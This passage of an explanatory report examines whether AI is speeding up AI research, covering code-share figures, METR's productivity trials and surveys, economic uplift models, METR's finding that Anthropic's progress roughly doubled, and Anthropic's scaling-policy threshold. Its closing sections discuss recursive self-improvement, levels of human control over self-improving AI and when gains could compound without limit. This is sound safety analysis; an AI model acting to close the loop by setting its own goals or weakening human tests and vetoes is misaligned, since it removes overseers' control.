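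Other figures are simply the share of a company's code that AI writes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put his company's share at about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Google's share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers review this code, The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports. Much of it has nothing to do with training Gemini, because Google also runs a search engine, an email service and many other products.

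One OpenAI team decided that its engineers would write no code by hand. In five months, three engineers directing agents merged about 1,500 changes and built a product of roughly a million lines, which hundreds of people inside the company have used. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it helps, because this project's share would stay at 100% even if the engineers became much more or less productive.

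### Why more code is not the same as more research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later disputed reports that Anthropic had reached this level. Redwood Research also guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that engineers remain responsible for what they merge, so the guess could be right only if code quality had fallen a lot. But well-written code can also have very little value.

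Measures of code output can also rise without more work getting done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing, and that programmers may split one task into several smaller ones.

Time estimates have a similar problem. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not save four years of labour, because without Claude nobody would have done the work.

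Research also involves reading, thinking of experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI speeds up only the coding, the benefit depends on how much a researcher can do with extra code when the other work takes as long as before.

### Kwa's calculation

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much researcher uplift would follow from an eightfold rise in code. Kwa used a production function, a formula from economics that gives total output for any amounts of the inputs. The most common kind is called Cobb-Douglas. With code as one input and everything else a researcher does as the other, it is

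research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If code rises 8 times and other work stays the same, then

uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

The uplift is much smaller than 8 because extra code adds less and less when the other work doesn't keep up. It also depends heavily on β, which Kwa is quite uncertain about. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift is 2, and if they spent two thirds, it is 4.

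The uplift may depend less on how well code can substitute for other work than one might expect, because the amount of code being written suggests that some substitution is possible. If code couldn't substitute for thought at all, every experiment would need a fixed amount of each. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then run at most twice as many experiments, even if coding took no time, so the uplift could never exceed 2. Those experiments would need only twice as much code, but Anthropic's contributors are producing 8 times as much. If they use their time sensibly, the extra code must be useful to them even without extra thought.

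Kwa makes this precise with a more general formula, the CES function, which has an additional parameter σ. This is the elasticity of substitution. It is low when two inputs are useful only together, like left and right shoes, and high when one can replace the other, like butter and margarine. A σ of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. For each value, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce 8 times as much code, assuming that they divide their time in the best way:

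| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, researchers with faster tools move their time to other work. They can then produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases, because extra code is worth much less when the speed-up is large. Kwa rules out values of σ below about 0.5, since Anthropic's researchers presumably still spend more than 17% of their time coding.

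The two effects cancel so closely partly by luck. When σ is near 1, they cancel almost exactly if code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output had risen 30-fold, a σ of 0.5 would give an uplift of about 3.5 and a σ of 1.5 would give about 7.0. With an eightfold rise, the same two values give 2.75 and 2.86.

Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code much more than important code. Under assumptions about the mix of the two that Kwa considers reasonable, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

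### Wordy code, useless code and enjoyable code

All of these results depend on the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is equal to a line from before AI, and METR's own data cast doubt on this. In its 2025 trial, ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. That estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, its real output rose only about 4.4 times (8 ÷ 1.83). Cobb-Douglas then gives an uplift of 2.1, and Kwa's version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

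Kwa thinks wordiness can't explain much more than that, because most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. At the end of 2025, when this was already the case, output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Wordiness could explain much of this later growth only if the newer models were much wordier than the ones they replaced, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't.

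Some of the code may be new but matter little. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project and a complete second statistical analysis done for one check. Such things can be worth building. If AI makes a tool 25 times as fast to build, it is worth building even if it has only a twenty-fifth of the value of core code that would take as long by hand. The production function already accounts for some of this, since extra code brings diminishing returns. The estimate is too high only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts.

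Researchers might spend more of their time coding because they enjoy it. Kwa's method infers the value of code from how much researchers choose to write, which works only if they choose what is best for their research. In the row of the table where σ is 2, coding is 4.8 times as fast, researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.91. If σ is really 1 and they spend 83% of their time coding because it has become fun, they still produce 8 times as much code, but they do only a third as much of everything else, and the uplift is √(8 × ⅓), or about 1.6. So the result is robust to σ only if researchers allocate their time well. Anthropic could narrow down the uplift by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding, but it would also need to know why they spend that much.

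Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. If AI also increased the output of non-coding work by a factor of 1.3, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who ran the 2025 trial with Joel Becker, thinks it plausible that a researcher is twice as productive but doesn't think one measure is enough to establish it. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and low-value code roughly doubles the count on top of that, the amount of real code has increased only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, and no published data rule this out.

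### Why a direct test has become difficult

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks for which each programmer could use AI, and compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, wordier code or smaller tasks could not make AI look more productive.

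The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%. The participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now many generations old, so the slowdown is very weak evidence about current models. The gap between what people believed and what happened is more worrying, because many newer estimates depend on people's beliefs.

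In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more of them. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

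Those are the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI cuts half of a programmer's tasks from ten hours to one and makes no difference to the other half. If the programmer submits only the other half, the trial finds no benefit. Agents also made working time harder to measure, since people did something else while they waited. METR's proposed remedies include shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which researchers choose the tasks. METR later used the second approach to compare two Claude models on a fixed fine-tuning task, but no group in that trial worked without AI.

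Instead of running a trial, Epoch AI used the public record of changes to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to estimate how much time AI saves. Three language models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, the 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of this work, which no one could do in a day without AI. But the estimate was below 12 hours on three quarters of the days, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI. The contributors may also have done work that does not appear in this record.

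In a poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams in March 2026, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because of the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

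In its own survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics, managers and other technical workers, from February to April 2026, METR distinguished between speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value is how much more useful the person's work has become, so it doesn't count time saved on tasks that were hardly worth doing. The median reported gain was 3 times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR asked about value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

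METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

The figure of 4 from Anthropic's poll is probably closer to a measure of speed. METR suspects that respondents in Anthropic's surveys imagine doing their current AI-assisted tasks by hand. That would count the four years those 800 fixes would have taken by hand, even though nobody would have spent that time on them. But Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents and are probably more practised at using it, so their true gain may well be larger than 2. Kwa's 2.5 falls between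 the two surveys' figures, but this is only weak support, because both figures could be too high for the same reason.

### What the next model gains

Coding agents mainly add labour for building and repairing the software that trains, tests and serves models. The codebase in Anthropic's figures also includes products such as claude.ai, so only part of the eightfold increase can help with the next model. Agents could plausibly make the people who work on that model 2 to 2.5 times as productive, but the evidence doesn't exclude a factor of 1.5. The overall speed-up is smaller than the productivity gain because experiments also need chips.

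Engineers at these companies can now give a model a vague problem, whereas AlphaEvolve's users had to supply a working program and a scoring function. But the engineer still decides that the problem matters, and OpenAI's record of interventions fits Byrnes's forecast that people will have to keep intervening. At Anthropic, however, the rate at which staff correct or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year.

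Checking code has not sped up as much as writing it. Tests catch many errors automatically, but they don't show whether the software was worth building, and the automated reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind Anthropic's past failures. As long as people have to read much of the code, writing it faster mostly adds to the backlog waiting for their review.

Code that Claude writes goes into the systems that train later Claudes, which write more code in turn. By Kwa's basic formula, the uplift rises from 1.6 to 2.4 to 2.8 over the three most recent quarters. But each new Claude also benefited from more computing power and from people's ideas, and Anthropic has not published how much of the improvement came from code that an earlier Claude wrote.

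## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models improve requires its internal records, since lines of code and staff polls don't measure this. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of its records. In an assessment of 5 November, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research is the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

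### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

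Some of the records covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR could date each model from the day most employees got access to it, whereas outsiders see only the public launches. METR used Anthropic's scores for these models and did not request or receive access to test them itself.

Including the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. METR says that they also make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. With only the public models, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further than METR and considers this argument untenable once the unreleased models are included.

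### From test scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark is a poor measure of several years of progress. Early models fail nearly all of it, later ones pass nearly all of it, and after that it can't tell a good model from a better one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability, C, lies above or below the benchmark's difficulty, D:

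expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program estimates *C*, *D* and *a* by looking for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks.

On a benchmark with a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability brings it to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. Near the top of a test, a small rise in score therefore implies a large gain in capability. A rise from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the models score close to full marks. A few faulty questions could then noticeably shift the result.

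METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means it now rises by 19. Anthropic would then be making almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
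| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the assumed spread of task difficulty. Test scores show which benchmarks are harder, but give much less information about how much harder the hardest ones are. The further those lie above the rest, the more progress the newest models must have made. METR tried different assumptions and found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The low end, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

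METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the figure of 1.9 exaggerates the change. Other developers may also have sped up less than Anthropic, in which case the 1.4 is little evidence about Anthropic's own progress.

The index is based on tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link between these tasks and broader ability is uncertain. Models have also done best on such tasks elsewhere, but no model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for the organisation's own daily work. Progress on the index can therefore double in pace while the judgement that research needs improves more slowly.

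Most of METR's team settled on "about twice" after considering both the index and evidence that isn't public.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could tell readers that material had been removed and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR freely published its main conclusions and much of its analysis of the index. It could not describe several important measures of Anthropic's internal progress, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A table in the assessment lists what is missing.

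Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

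Several other facts affect how far to trust that judgement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

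METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it shows overall. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as suggesting that this evidence is stronger than what METR published, and that may be right.

### How much of the change is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest explanation other than AI, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

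In the interviews, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so people skipped some experiments, but that with AI they now try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

Suppose the pace has exactly doubled, from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. AI's overall speed-up, meaning how many times faster capabilities advance with AI than without it, is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation treats any help that AI gave before October 2025 as part of the old pace, so the full effect may be larger. Still, METR's central figures support the claim that progress is twice as fast, but not that AI made it twice as fast.

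METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

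### Cotra's inference about labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how large that productivity gain would have to be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. A better algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computing power is worth as much as twice the chips. Suppose that algorithms used to provide two thirds of the progress and training compute the other third, and that training compute goes on growing as before. Let g be the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. To double the total, it has to satisfy

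⅔ × g + ⅓ = 2, so g = 2.5

If algorithms provided only half of the earlier progress, g would have to be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it.

Finding better algorithms takes labour as well as research compute, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

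If research compute stays on its old path, labour has to grow by a factor of g squared, so g = 2 requires 4 times the labour and g = 3 requires 9 times.

The last step accounts for researchers finding the easy improvements first. In a simple example, a year of progress at the old pace makes further progress twice as hard, and hiring and new chips together double the research effort every year, which keeps the pace steady. At double the pace, a year of progress makes further progress four times as hard, while hiring and chips still only double the effort. AI has to make up the difference, so its contribution must keep growing to hold the new pace. Because Anthropic has already had some months of faster progress, Cotra estimates that the necessary increase in labour today is perhaps tenfold, but adds that substantially more or less is plausible.

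A tenfold increase is as though each researcher could think, read, talk and do everything else ten times faster, which is much more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff used emoji to vote on how much the company's best internal model speeds them up. They put it at about 12 times, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Staff at AI companies have probably overestimated their gains before, so the agreement between 10 and 12 may well be luck. Kwa's July estimate for coding agents alone was only about 2.5.

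### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already done a similar calculation when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. The formula, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gives labour slightly more weight:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Greenblatt uses "labour" to mean the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, in meetings as well as in coding, to get as much done without AI as they do with it. Hiring four times as many people would help much less than making everyone four times as fast. Like METR's survey measure of value, the factor leaves out time saved on low-value work.

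With 4 times the labour and no extra research compute, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of all progress to algorithms, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace takes about 5.3 times the labour. Greenblatt did not believe that Anthropic had reached 4 times the labour. He guessed that the real factor was about 1.55, which by the same formula speeds up overall progress by less than a fifth.

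The answer depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3:

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on research compute | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 times |

Greenblatt estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project would require a factor of about 8. All of these figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Accounting for it raises Cotra's estimate to 10.

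Kwa's figure of 2.5 does not fit well with a doubling in the pace of progress, since under Greenblatt's formula it makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Possible explanations are that researchers have gained much more since July or from uses other than coding, that the index overstates the acceleration, or that some other input has also grown.

### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the other input is research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, and every chip that runs experiments becomes more valuable. A company in this position has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company increases research compute by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula becomes

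algorithmic progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

If credit is divided according to the exponents, labour gets 55% and compute gets 45%. Applying that split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI's direct contribution and moves 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% still belongs to other factors.

This also changes how productive researchers need to be. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, which makes K 2.5, compared with 5.3 in Greenblatt's version without extra compute. Kwa's central estimate is also 2.5. The published evidence is therefore consistent with a doubling of overall progress without anything like a tenfold gain in labour. The match doesn't prove Tadepalli right, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much research compute the company added.

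METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the matter, since compute for final training runs can follow its earlier trend while compute for experiments grows faster. METR also reported no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can add more when it needs it. One researcher METR interviewed said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

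Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary that a Claude model wrote, includes Tadepalli's replies to several objections. One is that extra chips may become more and more expensive, because Anthropic has to buy them or take them away from training and from customers, so it would add fewer of them and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates, however, that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. If researchers and chips depend on each other more strongly than Greenblatt's formula assumes, the share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

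Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. But for AI to deserve 80% of the credit, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that depends so much on using its chips well. A much higher exponent on labour, around 0.9, would also support METR's figure. Tadepalli replies by citing Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Companies that divide their money according to what each input contributes would spend more on staff than on compute if labour mattered nine times as much.

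Public spending figures can't settle the question. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers. Fast growth in research compute also wouldn't be enough to support Tadepalli's argument, which requires that growth to have sped up after October 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the company wants to make visible to the public. A breakdown covering the whole period since 2024 that separated experiments from final training runs would test the argument directly.

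Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. On Tadepalli's account, AI supplied the extra labour and also made it worthwhile for Anthropic to add chips, so METR's 80% could still be right about the original cause. But without the extra chips, AI would have produced only about half of the gain. That matters more for recursive self-improvement, because a better model can start work across the company within a day, while more chips have to be made or taken from another use. Tadepalli concludes that this supports regulation that restricts research compute.

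### From "well short" to "met"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, commits the company to treating dramatically accelerated progress as a warning. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the reason is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

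When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that AI's effect on overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. It estimated that a doubling would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain it was seeing. By Greenblatt's formula, a gain of about fivefold would be enough. Anthropic also argued that if AI had already sped up the trend, earlier and weaker models must have been responsible, so the speedup was little evidence about the danger from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, since a stronger model should speed up research even more.

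In May, METR made the related complaint that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the models of the time posed very low risk, mostly because of evidence from outside the report.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post for security specialists, found the company noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

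METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

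In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. In the first week of November, it told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

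Expecting a doubling is enough to meet the policy's threshold, so Anthropic could declare it met without accepting METR's estimate for October. Its statement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that progress has already doubled. METR's estimate isn't an exact test of the policy either, because METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI mattered. METR's ratio would be too high for this purpose if Anthropic had a slow stretch before late 2025, which METR considers possible, and any help AI was already giving in 2025 would make it too low. Tadepalli's argument matters for the policy's other condition, because it attributes part of the faster progress to compute.

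### What goes into the faster pace

The interviews suggest that AI has mainly improved one input, the labour of implementing and running experiments. If Tadepalli is right, research compute has also grown and contributed almost as much. The gain for the whole process is probably about twofold on tasks with clear answers, though the published analyses are also consistent with a much smaller one. A twofold gain is far larger than the gain from a kernel that shortens a training run by 1%, and it is more relevant because it is measured on the resulting models.

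People still set the goals of Anthropic's research and make the most important contributions to training, so the process is not a closed loop. Benchmarks test the resulting models automatically, but they are becoming saturated, and therefore less reliable, just as the measured pace of progress rises. METR's staff checked Anthropic's interpretation of the results, but almost nobody else can check METR's own interpretation.

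The assessment gives only limited evidence on whether each gain leads to a larger one. METR compares two periods, which can show that progress has sped up but not whether it is still speeding up. METR thinks AI explains more of the acceleration now than it did in late 2025, which suggests that AI's contribution has grown over the year. Cotra points out that naively extrapolating from compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution would have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress that could help test this.

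## Whether the gains compound

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Progress could stay at this new speed, or the pace could double again, and then again sooner. Which happens depends on whether the gains compound, meaning that each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to find. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and treats it as the key issue in Good's argument.

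### The five cases side by side

| Case | What AI improved | Gain for the whole process | Who set the goal | What checked the result | Does the gain feed the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written reasoning (STaR, R1) | Training data | Unknown; large gains on mathematics and programming tests | Researchers | Answer keys, test suites | Yes, but it usually fades within a few rounds |
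| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Training code | Training 1% shorter | Engineers | A timer, then engineers | Hardly |
| Agents that run experiments | Labour, use of research compute | Unknown; 2.3 times an expert's efficiency on small tasks | Researchers, though agents chose the experiments | Hidden tests, monitors | Newer models choose better, but few of their results have reached a new model |
| Code at AI companies | Labour | Researchers perhaps 2 to 2.5 times as productive | Engineers | Tests, AI reviewers, people | Probably, by an unpublished amount |
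| Anthropic's overall pace | Labour, perhaps research compute | About twice the earlier pace, mostly due to AI | Researchers | Benchmarks, which METR interpreted | Unclear from two periods |

The last three rows overlap, so the table does not give five separate pieces of evidence for a loop. The last row covers a whole company, and the two rows above it include that company's agents and code. The largest gain is also the hardest to attribute. Google could time a kernel before and after the change, but nobody can compare Anthropic with the same company working without Claude.

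*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"; 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) compares a range of self-improving systems and finds the same cycle in all of them. The system proposes a change, runs it, tests it, keeps it if it works and starts again. The systems store the result in different places, such as a model's weights (R1) or a program (AlphaEvolve). This affects whether the gains compound, because the next round goes better only if the change reaches the system that does the improving.

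People chose the goal in every case. In Der Spiegel's article, the expert Yang says a truly self-learning system would only need to be told to develop a superintelligence.

### A scale of control

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sets out five levels of AI that improves itself. They hope that such AI could contain the rising cost of developing new models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* The levels, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes them, depend on which decisions people have handed over:

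1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what the model learns next.
4. It decides how the model adapts after release.
5. It can redesign the improvement process itself.

Most of the work in the five cases is at Level 1. DeepSeek designed R1's training, and Google's engineers picked the kernel. Anthropic's alignment agents come closer to Level 2, since they decided how to fix ten faults in a model, but researchers had named the faults. *Absolute Zero* is partly at Level 3, because the model sets its own exercises, though people chose the subject. Anthropic's work as a whole is a mix of Levels 1 and 2.

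The researchers also sorted 491 papers. They put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Yet sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem. A program that can rewrite its own improvement procedure may still fail to make it better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the five-level scheme itself separates structural recursion from effective recursion. Conversely, gains from a Level 1 system could compound if people kept feeding its results back and each result helped enough.

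Level 5 also falls short of a closed loop, because people may still set objectives, protect the tests, grant computing power and veto releases. OpenAI's safety framework uses speed as a measure instead. One sign of its highest risk level, Critical, is that generational improvements in models keep arriving in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. OpenAI's policy at that level is to halt further development until it has defined suitable safeguards. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up for Anthropic is well below fivefold, though the two use different starting points.

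An older classification by Roman Yampolskiy bears more directly on whether the gains compound. It distinguishes weak recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, from the strong kind, which improves the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

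### A gain and a loop

Let x be the size of a first gain, and suppose that every gain causes a further one g times as large. The total is

x + gx + g²x + … = x ÷ (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. With x = 1% and g = 0.5, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they add up to 2%. At g = 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

| g | Total from a first gain of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
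| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

(Adding percentages is accurate only while they are small, but the threshold at 1 is what matters here.)

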